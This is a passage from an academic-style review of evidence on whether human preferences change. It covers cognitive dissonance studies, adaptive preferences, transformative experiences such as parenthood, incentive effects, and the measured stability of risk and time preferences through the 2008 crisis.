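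The largest analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), combined 43 studies that avoid the problem, with 2,191 participants in all. It found a moderate effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that the effect appeared only because failed studies went unpublished. If scores in both groups were normally distributed, a difference of this size would mean that a randomly picked person who had made a choice would show more spreading than a randomly picked member of the control group about 61 per cent of the time.

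Most of these experiments measured ratings, but economists care more about choices with money at stake. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment with lotteries such as a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants chose between this lottery and a plainly worse one, for example one with a top prize 20 pence lower. Others chose between it and a plainly better one. The experimenters could therefore decide at random who would choose the original lottery and who would reject it. Everyone then chose between it and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, a 38 per cent chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. Over eight such choices, people who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, and people who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

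This analysis covered 586 people rather than the planned 650, because the researchers excluded anyone who had ever picked a plainly worse lottery. It would still very likely have detected an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. However, the result does not contradict Enisman and colleagues, because these choices should not have caused any dissonance. Nobody regrets turning down a lottery that is identical except for a smaller prize. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say they were testing the mere act of choosing, and that nobody has yet found a good way to test hard choices between economic goods.

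Dissonance theory predicts that people who write an essay against their own opinion will move further towards the view they defended if they feel free to refuse, because they experience more dissonance. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference between people who had been reminded that they could refuse and people who had simply been told to write. Both groups' attitudes differed from those of people who wrote on a neutral topic, so writing the arguments may have persuaded them whether or not they felt they had a choice. A reanalysis of the same data, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, suggests that the laboratory settings and changes since the original studies could explain the failure to replicate.

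### What changes in the chooser

Daryl Bem proposed instead that spreading occurs because people work out what they like by observing what they do. Alós-Ferrer and Granic illustrate this with a shopper who remembers buying a brand of shampoo, assumes she must have had a good reason, and buys it again. She had actually chosen it the first time because she was in a hurry or it was on special offer. On Bem's explanation, she has acquired a false belief about the shampoo but wants the same things from a shampoo as before, whereas on Festinger's, her taste has changed. Her ratings could be the same either way, so the meta-analyses cannot show which explanation is right.

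Some of the change may also happen before the choice. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, imagine someone who rates both a chocolate bar and an orange highly because both taste good. When she has to choose between them, she can't decide on taste alone, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. Afterwards she rates the orange higher because health is still on her mind. In Dietrich and List's terms, healthiness has become one of the properties that motivate her. Her ranking changed because of the thinking that the choice required, not because of the act of choosing. Lee and Pezzulo report that in earlier data, ratings given after a choice contained more information about the choice than ratings given before it, which would not happen if spreading were only noise. But their account can't explain the result with the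 imaginary holiday destinations, since people had nothing to think about except strings of letters.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Sharot and colleagues tested people again after three years. Izuma and Murayama object that people made the control choices three years after the others, possibly with a different amount of noise. They add that Sharot and colleagues reported no significant difference between the two conditions then. Most of the good evidence therefore concerns changes within a single session. An economist who assumes that tastes are constant over a year could treat these changes as brief disturbances, as long as people's later choices do not build on them.

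### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, though he never chose to go without them. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to describe how people's preferences adapt to what they can get, without their intending or noticing it.

Strictly, the fox in the fable changes a belief. Suppose he begins with a credence of 0.9 that the grapes are sweet, and eating them has a utility of 10 if they are sweet and −10 if they are sour. The expected utility of eating them is 9 − 1 = 8. If his credence falls to 0.2, the expected utility falls to 2 − 8 = −6. But he could also lose interest in sweet grapes while his credence stays at 0.9. If their utility fell to 0, the expected utility of eating the grapes would be 0 − 1 = −1. In both cases he walks away content. We could tell the cases apart by having a trustworthy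 bird taste the grapes and report that they are sweet, since the fox would want them again only if he still cared for sweet grapes.

Elster treated the change of belief as rationalisation and kept the term "adaptive preference" for the change of desire. He distinguished both from "character planning", in which a person deliberately cultivates new wants. A fox who knew that he would never reach the grapes might set out to develop a taste for blackberries, which grow near the ground. He would know what he was doing and why, like a Stoic or a Buddhist who works at wanting less. Elster thought that character planning tends to raise people's opinion of what they can have, whereas adaptation tends to lower their opinion of what they can't have.

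He offered a test for distinguishing adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the country and the city and prefers the city has probably learned something, and she should still prefer the city after moving back to the country. If she instead prefers whichever place she is living in, her preference is adapting to her circumstances. The test is useful but not conclusive, because a person who has spent forty years adjusting to a restriction may not recover her old wants when it ends.

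Some experimental evidence supports adaptation. Shortly before the 2000 presidential election in the United States, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different forecasts of the result. Supporters of both parties rated a victory for either candidate as more desirable when the forecast made it seem more likely. If the forecasts had only made an outcome less surprising, the gap in desirability between the candidates would have stayed the same, as it did for Bradley's lecturer and her two courses, but here the gap changed. However, a partisan who expects her candidate to lose may tell herself that the other candidate would govern better than she had feared, which would be a change of belief, like the fox's.

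*Three analyses of sour grapes* treats adaptive preferences as a problem of how to relate the decisions a person makes in different situations. The problem has practical consequences. If a town has no railway, its residents may say they don't want to travel by train. A planner who took this as a fixed taste would underestimate how many of them would use a new line. Similarly, a few years after an existing line closed, the closure might seem to have done little harm because residents had stopped wanting the line.

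### Learning what something is like

The person who moved to a new city has also had ten years of experiences there. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguished two ways an experience can transform someone. An *epistemically* transformative experience teaches her what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way. Paul's example is tasting durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, for the first time. A *personally* transformative experience changes her core preferences or how she understands herself.

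Tasting durian need not change any fundamental preference. Suppose someone thinks beforehand that there is a 30 per cent chance the taste will be worth 8 to her and a 70 per cent chance it will be worth −4. Its expected utility is 2.4 − 2.8 = −0.4, so she narrowly prefers not to try it. If a friend persuades her to try it and she finds the taste is worth 8, she will order it next time. She has learned how much she likes durian, but her preference for food she enjoys has not changed. Paul doubts that she could have assigned these numbers sensibly before tasting it. If Paul is right, she may have had no preference about durian until then. Strohmaier and Messerli note that if preferences can be incomplete, gaining one where there was none also counts as a preference change.

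Paul's main example is having a first child, which she thinks is usually transformative in both ways. Nobody can know beforehand what it will be like to be attached to their particular child, and the attachment may change how much a parent cares about her career, her friends and her own comfort. This makes it hard for a prospective parent to decide whether to have a child, since her preferences may be different afterwards.

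We could test Aethelred by having him rank two fully described lives, once before the event and once after, but this test works less well for parents. If a woman ranks a childless life above parenthood before the birth and below it afterwards, what she wants may have changed, or she may want the same things and only now understand what the description of parenthood meant. If Paul is right, no description could have told her this beforehand, so the experience that might change her tastes also changes what she knows about the options.

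A defender of stable preferences could say that a new mother always wanted to look after the people she loved, and the baby is now one of them. That explains why she gets up at night for the baby, but it explains less well why she might lose interest in work she could still do, or begin to care about children she has never met.

### What happens to new parents

Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, can show whether parents' preferences change on average. Katja Görlitz and Marcus Tamm tracked people's willingness to take risks in a large German household panel. Both men and women became considerably more averse to risk when they had a child. The change began as early as two years before the birth, was largest soon after it, and disappeared as the child grew older.

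This timing does not fit a lasting change in core preferences. The change begins two years before the birth, so meeting the child cannot have caused it, though planning for a family might have. The later recovery also suggests that circumstances played a large part. A parent with a baby has more to lose from an accident or a failed business, so she could avoid risks without caring any differently about safety, money or the child's welfare. As the child becomes more independent, she has less reason to be cautious.

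Questions about values come closer to what Paul has in mind. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist, Sointu Leikas and Markku Verkasalo measured people's values before and after they became parents. New mothers came to give more weight to security, conformity and tradition, and less to novelty and independence, but they did not find the same shift in new fathers. The result for fathers is some evidence against the idea that parenthood usually reorganises a person's core preferences. However, the average could stay the same even if every father changed, with some becoming more ambitious and others less so.

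People also choose many of the events that might change them. Anat Bardi and colleagues followed police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had migrated to Britain. In all three cases, people's values already suited their new situation early on, which suggests they had chosen it partly because of those values. The migrants, whose lives had changed most, showed the clearest further change towards the values of their new setting. A survey that compared parents with childless people at one time could not separate the effect of parenthood on values from the effect of values on the choice to become a parent. Events that people do not choose, such as wars and disasters, are better tests of whether experience changes preferences.

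Repeated experience, like a single large event, could change preferences. People come to want more of some things by consuming them regularly, though Stigler and Becker would attribute this to a change in shadow prices rather than in preferences.

### How institutions shape wants

The economist Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences*, a 1998 survey, that markets and other economic institutions affect people's values and tastes as well as distributing goods. People take cues from institutions about what kind of situation they are in, so someone may bargain hard in a shop and share freely at home. Paying people for a task can weaken their other reasons for doing it. Institutions also determine which habits bring success and which people others imitate. Adults' work affects the traits they develop and those they encourage in their children. If Bowles is right, an economist who compares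 two institutions by how well they satisfy existing preferences leaves out their effect on those preferences, as Albert and Hahnel complained.

Bowles has made much use of a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. When parents arrived late to collect their children, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose to about twice its earlier level, although in standard theory a fine should reduce lateness by making it more costly. The centres abolished the fine after week sixteen, but lateness stayed at the higher level. It did not rise in this way at the four centres that never had a fine.

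One explanation is that parents had been punctual out of consideration for the teachers, but the fine turned the teachers' extra time into something they could buy, and they still saw it that way after the fine was removed. Bowles later distinguished two effects of incentives. An incentive may bring out different motives while it is in force, much as a change of situation changes what motivates an agent in Dietrich and List's model, or it may change the motives that people learn and keep. The parents' continued lateness is evidence for a lasting change, although the study followed them for only four weeks after the fine ended.

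Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation in terms of beliefs. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre would do if they were often late, and it might have refused to keep their child. They learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still knew this after the centre abolished the fine. On this explanation, parents would have kept arriving late even if they cared about teachers as much as before. Deciding between the explanations would require finding out whether the same parents became less considerate towards teachers in matters where they had learned nothing from the fine, such as helping to tidy up.

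### When it pays to let preferences move

In *Coping with Complexity* (1984), Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod argued that it might be useful for experience to change preferences. The agent in their model acts on an incomplete or mistaken picture of a complicated world. She compares the utility she expected from an action with the utility she experiences, and the gap between them changes her utility function. When something turns out better than she expected, she comes to value it more.

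A simplified example shows how this could help. A factory manager decides how many hours a week, *m*, to spend maintaining the machines. Her weekly profit, in hundreds of pounds, is really 10*m* − *m*². She believes it is 4*m* − *m*², because she doesn't know that well-kept machines also produce fewer faulty goods. If she cares only about profit, she chooses 2 hours, expects a profit of 4 and gets 16. She attributes the extra profit to good trading conditions, so she never corrects her belief and keeps choosing 2 hours every week.

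Now suppose the pleasant surprises make her fond of maintenance, so that each hour is worth an extra *w* to her. She maximises 4*m* − *m*² + *wm* by choosing (4 + *w*) ÷ 2 hours.

| Extra value she puts on an hour of maintenance | Hours she chooses | Real profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 6 | 5 | 25 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 14 | 9 | 9 |

As her fondness grows from 0 to 6, profit rises from 16 to 25, the highest possible, though she still misunderstands how the factory works. But profit still exceeds her expectations at every level of maintenance, so she can't tell from these surprises when to stop. Once her fondness passes 12, she earns less than she would have with fixed utilities.

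She therefore does better than a manager with fixed utilities only if four conditions hold. First, her beliefs must be wrong in a way she does not correct. Second, the surprises must come from the thing she learns to value. If a competitor's bankruptcy had caused the extra profit, her fondness for maintenance would only have wasted her time. Third, her tastes must change slowly enough, or fade quickly enough, not to overshoot. Fourth, the factory must change slowly enough that last month's surprises are still a reasonable guide to this month's work.

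The comparison also needs a fixed standard, which here is profit, something she wanted from the start. If we judged her by whatever utilities she ended up with, she could do well just by coming to like what she already had, as the fox does. So the example gives her a reason to let her liking for maintenance change, because this serves her fixed wish for profit, but it gives no reason to let every preference change.

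If the manager understood her mistake, she could correct her belief instead of changing her utility. A manager who believed profit was 10*m* − *m*² and had no fondness for maintenance would also choose 5 hours. As with the factory bets, a new utility and a new belief lead to the same choice, but the new belief would be more useful elsewhere, for instance in deciding whether to buy more reliable machines. The argument for changing utilities is therefore strongest for people who know their understanding is poor but can't tell where it is wrong. Such a person might reasonably trust a growing liking for something that keeps turning out well, even if she couldn't say what it was good for. This liking would be a fundamental preference by Strohmaier and Messerli's definition, because it wouldn't be based on her wish for profit or any other preference.

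## How fast preferences and beliefs move when measured

Researchers cannot observe preferences directly, so they test whether preferences change by giving the same people the same questions or gambles months or years apart and comparing the responses. They have done this mostly for attitudes to risk, less often for patience and generosity, and have rarely recorded people's beliefs at the same time.

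### Averages, ranks and errors

Suppose three investors say how much of £100 they would put into shares, then answer again after a market crash. Their answers might change in two ways.

| Investor | Before the crash | After, if all become more cautious | After, if Ann and Cal trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £30 | £20 | £70 |
| Ben | £50 | £40 | £50 |
| Cal | £70 | £60 | £30 |

If all three become more cautious, the average falls from £50 to £40, but Ann is still the most cautious and Cal the boldest. If Ann and Cal trade places, the average stays at £50 but the order reverses. Rank-order stability is the extent to which people keep their places in the order. Psychologists usually measure it by correlating people's first and second scores. This test–retest correlation is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) notes in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* that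 psychologists call a trait stable when its rank-order stability is high, even if each person's level changes. Stigler and Becker's assumption of constant preferences is stricter, and either change would violate it.

People also answer imprecisely, because they misread a question, guess, or happen to be in a good mood. Suppose lasting differences between people account for 60 per cent of the variance in their scores, and random error, different each time, accounts for the other 40 per cent. The measure then has a reliability of 0.6. In general,

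test–retest correlation = reliability × correlation between people's true levels.

If nobody's attitude changes, the true levels correlate perfectly, but the scores correlate only 0.6. Someone who scores 20 points above the average the first time will, on average, score only 12 points above it the second time, even though her attitude has not changed.

A single correlation therefore can't distinguish a changing trait from a constant but badly measured one. A third round of questions helps tell them apart. Suppose scores correlate 0.48 from one year to the next but only 0.384 over two years. If the trait were constant, the two figures would be equal. If true levels drift in small, independent steps, the reliability is 0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 0.384 = 0.6, and the true levels correlate 0.8 from year to year.

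This problem affects averages less, since random errors largely cancel out in a big sample. If hundreds of people become more cautious on average, carelessness is unlikely to explain the change.

### Asking again years later

The largest collection of retest correlations is for attitudes to risk. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 33 long-running surveys, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. They estimated reliability separately for three kinds of measure.

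| Kind of measure | Example | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How willing are you to take risks in general? | 0.61 |
| Reported behaviour | How many times did you drink alcohol last week? | 0.60 |
| Choice task | Choosing between lotteries, for real or imaginary money | 0.25 |

Even if people's attitudes to risk never changed, their results in two rounds of a typical choice task would correlate at only about 0.25. Economists have traditionally preferred such tasks to survey questions, so much of the apparent instability in their data may come from measurement error in the tasks.

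Bagaïni and colleagues found that correlations fell substantially as the interval between measurements grew, especially for self-ratings and reported behaviour. Random error of a constant size would reduce the correlation equally after one year and after ten, so some people's attitudes must have changed relative to other people's. Self-ratings were somewhat less stable than major personality traits, and were most stable in middle age. Schildberg-Hörisch's earlier review also described individual risk preferences as persistent and moderately stable, but not stable enough to fit the assumption that they never change.

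Over a few weeks, genuine change ought to be small. Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, tested Dutch students twice, five to ten weeks apart, and concluded that their attitudes were remarkably stable. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, report that the correlations between the two tests were 0.36 to 0.68 for risk and 0.61 to 0.68 for patience. They also collected results from many other experiments, where correlations in samples of at least 100 people ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. Correlations were not clearly lower over longer intervals, unlike in the much larger collection by Bagaïni and colleagues. Chuang and Schechter warn that the true figures may be lower, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up their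 results and journals are less likely to accept them.

*Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (Meier and Sprenger, 2015) reports a particularly careful test of whether people's patience changes. It studied people on low incomes who came to a centre in Boston for free tax help. In 2007 and again in 2008, each person made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one in ten received what they had chosen. The pattern of choices across all participants was almost identical in the two years. Among the 203 people who came back and gave orderly answers both times, 73 per cent of individual choices were the same, and the correlation between choices was 0.46. Correlations were lower for measures of how steeply each person discounted the future, which were calculated from the same choices. They were 0.36 for present bias, the extra weight a person gives to money available now, and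 0.25 for the monthly discount rate.

To judge whether a correlation of 0.46 is low, Meier and Sprenger simulated people whose preferences never changed but who made random errors. With errors as large as they had estimated from their own data, the simulated choices correlated 0.09 between rounds. With smaller errors, in the range that earlier experiments had found, they correlated 0.45. Random errors could therefore produce the real correlation without any change in preferences. The simulation is a rough guide, though, because nearly all the simulated people contradicted themselves within a single list of choices, while only 14 per cent of the real people did.

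Meier and Sprenger used tax records to check whether the instability followed changes in people's lives, as one might expect if real changes in preferences had caused it. About a quarter of the returning participants had seen their income rise by at least 30 per cent, but changes in income, employment, family size and tax refund barely predicted whose choices would change. This is consistent with random error, or with changes in taste whose causes don't appear on a tax return.

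### What the questions measure

Chuang and Schechter's own data come from villages in Paraguay, where researchers ran surveys and experiments between 2002 and 2010.

| Measure | Years | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to gamble, two different tasks | 2002 and 2007 | 140 | 0.07 |
| Willingness to gamble, same hypothetical task | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | −0.06 |
| Patience, same hypothetical task | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | 0.43 |
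| Money given anonymously to another household | 2007 and 2009 | 41 | −0.11 |
| Share of fellow villagers one trusts | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | 0.53 |
| Share of fellow villagers one trusts | 2002 and 2010 | 39 | 0.44 |

The villagers' measured attitudes to risk in 2007 showed no relation to those in 2009. But many villagers seem not to have understood the task. One question offered a choice between 50,000 guaraníes for certain and an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. The gamble could not leave anyone worse off, yet 19 per cent refused it in 2007 and 27 per cent in 2009. If equally many accepted it without understanding it, 38 per cent of the villagers were confused in 2007 and 54 per cent in 2009. However, leaving out those who refused did not raise the correlations, although the remaining sample was very small.

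The villagers' answers about trust were much steadier, even over eight years. Chuang and Schechter count trust as a social preference but acknowledge that it may partly measure beliefs. A villager who says she trusts half her neighbours is largely saying what she expects them to do, so some of the study's steadiest answers may have recorded beliefs.

Different measures of the same preference also disagree when taken at the same time. Anderson and Mellor, in *Are risk preferences stable?*, compared people's choices in a paid experiment with their answers to survey questions about hypothetical gambles, and found that most people's attitudes to risk differed between the two. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between pairs of risk measures, and about 0.1 or less between pairs of different kinds. Low reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in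 these correlations. The measures therefore seem to capture different things, and a high retest correlation for one is little evidence about the others. Reported smoking had a reliability of 0.91, but a smoker's habit depends on addiction as well as on how she feels about risk. Someone may also call herself a risk-taker for decades because she likes to think of herself that way.

### Disasters, wars and training programmes

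Large shocks are easy to date, but studies of how they affect preferences conflict so much that Chuang and Schechter call the results "amazingly divergent". Of the studies they cite on earthquakes, floods and other natural disasters, five found that people became more averse to risk, six found that they became less averse, and two found no effect or no consistent one. Studies of war and political violence also disagree about risk, trust and generosity. Researchers usually have no measurements from before the event, and it is hard to find an otherwise similar group that escaped it.

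A disaster can change people's choices without changing their tastes. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of her total wealth in pounds, and she can have £50 for certain or an even chance of £120 or nothing. With no other money, she takes the £50, because √50 = 7.07 and half of √120 is 5.48. With savings of £1,000, she gambles, because √1,050 = 32.40 and the average of √1,120 and √1,000 is 32.54. If a flood destroyed her savings, she would take the £50 instead, even though her utility function hadn't changed. The flood might also make her expect more floods, which would be a change in belief. Chuang and Schechter describe an experiment by Cai and Song in which people who had suffered more disasters in an insurance game were more likely to buy real insurance afterwards, although their aversion to risk in a later game was no different.

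Measuring patience raises the same difficulty. Leandro Carvalho and colleagues found that Americans on low incomes were more eager to get money immediately just before payday than just after it. Their choices about non-monetary rewards did not change. The likely explanation is that they were short of cash before payday, not that they had become less patient.

Randomised experiments provide a comparison group. Utteeyo Dasgupta and colleagues used one to test Stigler and Becker's view that tastes stay fixed while skills and circumstances change. A random draw decided which women in Indian slums received vocational training, and the training had no effect on their attitudes to risk, as Stigler and Becker would predict. But in a randomised study in Nepal, Carvalho and colleagues offered some women savings accounts, and those women became more patient and more willing to take risks than the others.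 Stigler and Becker could answer that savings make it easier to bear a loss or to wait, so the women's tastes need not have changed.

The Indian result is also weaker evidence if the choice task was as unreliable as most such tasks. With a reliability of 0.25, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in women's true attitudes would appear as only 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2 standard deviations in their scores. Researchers would need about four times as many women to detect it as with a perfect measure.

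Marco Angrisani and colleagues tested professional traders and students before the pandemic and again during it, and found that neither group's attitude to risk had changed on average. Investors were demanding a higher return for holding risky assets at the time, which Angrisani and colleagues attributed to a change in beliefs. But they inferred that change from the stability of preferences. To compare how fast preferences and beliefs change, researchers have to measure both in the same people.

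### British investors through the crash

For *Who takes Risks When and Why* (2013), Weber, Weber and Nosić surveyed customers of Barclays' online brokerage four times at three-month intervals. More than 90 per cent of the first survey's respondents answered shortly before Lehman Brothers collapsed. Each time, the investors divided an imaginary £100,000 between UK shares and a safe investment paying 4 per cent. They rated how good they expected the market's returns to be over the next three months and how risky they thought it was, and forecast the return as a percentage. They also rated how likely they were to put a significant sum into a high-risk investment, as a measure of their attitude to risk.

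| Average answer | Sept 2008 | Dec 2008 | March 2009 | June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount put into shares | 56.0% | 52.8% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Attitude to risk (7 = boldest) | 3.34 | 3.63 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Perceived risk of the market (7 = highest) | 4.76 | 5.17 | 5.15 | 4.52 |
| Expected returns (7 = best) | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 4.20 |
| Forecast three-month return | 1.6% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

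The amount that investors put into shares changed significantly every time, as did several of their expectations, but their average attitude to risk did not change significantly between any two surveys. Weber and colleagues found that individual investors moved money into shares as they came to rate the market's returns as better or its risk as lower. Changes in attitude to risk had at most a marginally significant effect. Attitude to risk mattered more for explaining why one investor held more shares than another. Weber and colleagues conclude that financial advisers need not ask about attitudes to risk every quarter but should ask about expectations more often.

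This is the most direct support for the stability assumption among the studies of the crisis, but it has limits. Although the average was steady, a little under 44 per cent of the 89 people who answered all four surveys changed their attitude rating by at least two points on the seven-point scale. Some of this change must be error, because the rating came from a single question. Error also weakens any measured link between changes in attitude and changes in investment, because the difference between two imprecise answers contains the errors of both. However, the ratings of expectations also came from single questions, and they still predicted what people did.

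Expectations also explain the recovery better than the fall. Weber and colleagues estimate that investors put about 4.9 percentage points more into shares for each extra point in their rating of returns, and about 3.6 points less for each extra point of perceived risk. Applied to the averages in the table, these figures imply a rise of about 4 points between March and June 2009, more than half of the actual rise of 7. Between December and March, the quarter when investors retreated most, they imply a rise of about 1 point, but the portion invested in shares fell by 6. In Weber and colleagues' own test, expectations also failed to account for the change in that quarter, and investors' measured attitudes do not explain it either.

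Fear is one possible cause, and it may also have affected some of the answers about expectations. The investors' numerical forecasts come closest to credences, but changes in those forecasts did not predict changes in risk taking. The average forecast even rose while people were moving out of shares. Only the ratings in words predicted what they did, and Weber and colleagues think this is because those ratings include feelings such as hope and dread. Someone who calls the market extremely risky may think a loss is likely or may find the thought of one hard to bear. In decision theory, the first is a matter of credence and the second of utility.

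### Italian bank clients and a horror film

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2018), in *Time varying risk aversion*, found that attitudes to risk did change in the same crisis. They surveyed clients of an Italian bank before the crisis and again in 2009, and also had data on the clients' portfolios. One of their measures was the certainty equivalent of a gamble, the smallest sure sum a person would accept in its place. If a client would give up an even chance of €10,000 for €4,000 but no less, her certainty equivalent is €4,000. Clients were substantially more averse to risk after the crisis, both by this measure and by their answers to a question in words, and those whose attitudes had changed sold more of their shares.

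Guiso and colleagues considered four explanations: lower wealth, lower expected income, a change in the probabilities people perceived, and a change in the utility function brought on by emotion. Their data do not fit the first two. In a 2015 draft, they reported that risk aversion rose even among investors who had lost no money and probably no lifetime income. An experiment also counts against lower wealth. In *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, Dorlöchter and Amann imposed a loss on people while keeping their expectations of risk and return fixed, and the loss did not make them more risk averse. But a loss in a laboratory is much less frightening than a banking crisis.

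To test whether fear alone could have such an effect, Guiso and colleagues showed some students a gruesome five-minute scene from the horror film *Hostel*. Their certainty equivalents were 27 per cent lower than those of students who had not watched it. For someone who would otherwise have asked for €4,000, that is a drop to €2,920. The scene contained no information about money. If it changed the students' utility functions, preferences can change faster than most beliefs do.

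According to Advisor.ca, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania think the film works through memory, by reminding viewers of danger. Guiso and colleagues leave open whether fear changes the shape of the utility function or makes bad outcomes more salient, and the experiment's numbers fit both explanations. If the utility of *x* euros is *x* raised to some power, a fall in that power from 0.76 to 0.56 would lower the certainty equivalent of an even chance of €10,000 from about €4,000 to about €2,900. The same drop would occur if utility stayed at one per euro and the weight that the student gives to winning fell from 0.40 to 0.29. She is unlikely to believe that an even chance is a 29 per cent chance, so this weight would describe her attention rather than her belief. Standard expected utility theory does not include such a weight.

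The film experiment also doesn't show how long such a change lasts. Schildberg-Hörisch treats the effects of emotion and stress as temporary variations around a fairly persistent level. On that view, the frightened students would soon return to normal. The bank's clients are harder to explain this way, because they answered the second survey months after the worst of the panic. Their ranking relative to one another also seems to have changed, since Chuang and Schechter calculate a correlation of only 0.13 between clients' answers two years apart. But if the question had a reliability of 0.25, like the average choice task, the correlation between their true attitudes would have been 0.13 ÷ 0.25 = 0.52.

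The British and Italian results may be easier to reconcile than they look. The British series began in September 2008, after shares had already fallen by about 12 per cent in three months, so some investors may have become more cautious before the first survey. The measures also differed, since the British participants described themselves while the Italian participants priced a gamble. So did the samples. The British investors were experienced traders, 93 per cent of them men, and only 479 of the 19,251 customers whom Barclays first invited completed the survey. *Financial Risk Aversion, Economic Crises and Past Risk Perception* (Bucciol and Miniaci, 2012), a preliminary analysis of Dutch households from 1993 to 2011, found that self-rated aversion to risk was not stable and changed differently for different types of investor.

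### Growing up in a depression

In their 2011 paper *Depression Babies*, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found differences in financial risk-taking that last for decades, which fear can't explain if it fades. In American surveys from 1960 to 2007, people who had lived through years of low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Those who did own shares put less of their money into them. Recent returns mattered most, especially for the young, but the effect of earlier ones faded only slowly.

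The people who were more cautious about financial risk were also more pessimistic about future returns, so their caution may not reflect a lasting change in taste. Someone who has mostly seen share prices fall may avoid shares because she has learned to expect low returns, and her answer to a question about taking financial risks may reflect the same expectation. Malmendier and Nagel compared people of different ages in different years rather than following individuals from childhood, so they could not check whether pessimism or caution came first.

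If the effect works through belief, it counts against the idea that beliefs change quickly. By the 1960s, someone who had been a young adult in 1930 had seen decades of better returns, and full records were publicly available. An agent who conditioned on all this evidence would give little extra weight to the returns she happened to live through.

### Beliefs that hardly move

For *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Stefano Giglio and colleagues surveyed clients of the American investment company Vanguard every two months and matched their answers to their accounts. Most of the variation in expectations came from lasting differences between investors, some of whom were consistently optimistic and others consistently pessimistic. Age, sex and wealth explained little of these differences. Expectations also had a smaller effect on portfolios than standard models predict. Changes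 in belief did little to predict when an investor would trade, though they helped predict what she bought or sold once she did.

The same team surveyed Vanguard's clients during the stock market crash of early 2020. On average, investors quickly became more pessimistic about the following year, but their expectations for the next ten years hardly changed. How fast a belief changes thus depends a great deal on what it is about.

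Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey looked at a much wider range of opinions in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). The paper uses 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart. Suppose someone answers yes in the first interview and no in the second. If she has changed her mind, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does, but if she has a settled opinion and sometimes answers carelessly, both should predict it equally well.

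For most questions, the answers fitted a pattern of settled opinions better than one of lasting change. Much of the change between interviews was temporary or due to error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. The survey mixes beliefs with values and habits, so these results don't show how fast beliefs alone change. But they do suggest that adults seldom revise their general outlook, although in decision theory people update on every piece of evidence.

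The studies that find fast beliefs and slow preferences have therefore tended to compare a specific belief with a general preference. Weber and colleagues compared people's expectations for the stock market over the next three months with their general attitude to risky investments. A three-month forecast is more naturally compared with the amount someone wants to hold in shares this quarter, a derived preference that moved just as quickly. General optimism about markets, the belief that corresponds to a general attitude to risk, was very persistent among Vanguard's clients.

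Most of this evidence also concerns only preferences about money, risk, patience and behaviour towards others. The studies usually span between a few weeks and ten years, though some surveys of attitudes to risk span twenty. They hardly cover the tastes for music, food or company that philosophers and economists often use as examples. A fairer test would follow general beliefs and general preferences in the same people for many years, using equally reliable measures, because whichever is measured less reliably will seem to change faster.

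## Choosing when preferences are expected to change

Even if preferences change, it might be irrational to let them, because someone whose preferences change can lose money for nothing. Suppose a woman has a ticket for an opera in December. In March she decides she would rather hear jazz, so she pays a dealer £1 to swap it for a ticket to a jazz concert on the same night. By June she prefers opera again and pays another £1 to swap back. She now has the ticket she started with and £2 less.

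In both March and June, she would rather have the opera ticket than have it and be £2 poorer, so she has lost by both sets of preferences. It would be different if she had got some use out of the first swap. Someone who pays to move to the coast in May and pays again to return to the city in October gets a summer by the sea for the money. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, list vulnerability to Dutch books (sets of trades that guarantee a loss) among the problems that arise when tastes change.

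### Changed tastes and changed beliefs

The woman could lose the same £2 without any change of taste. Suppose she only ever wants to hear the better performance. In March a critic convinces her that the jazz will be better, and in June another critic convinces her that the opera will be. She makes the same two swaps, but nobody would conclude that she should have kept her beliefs fixed.

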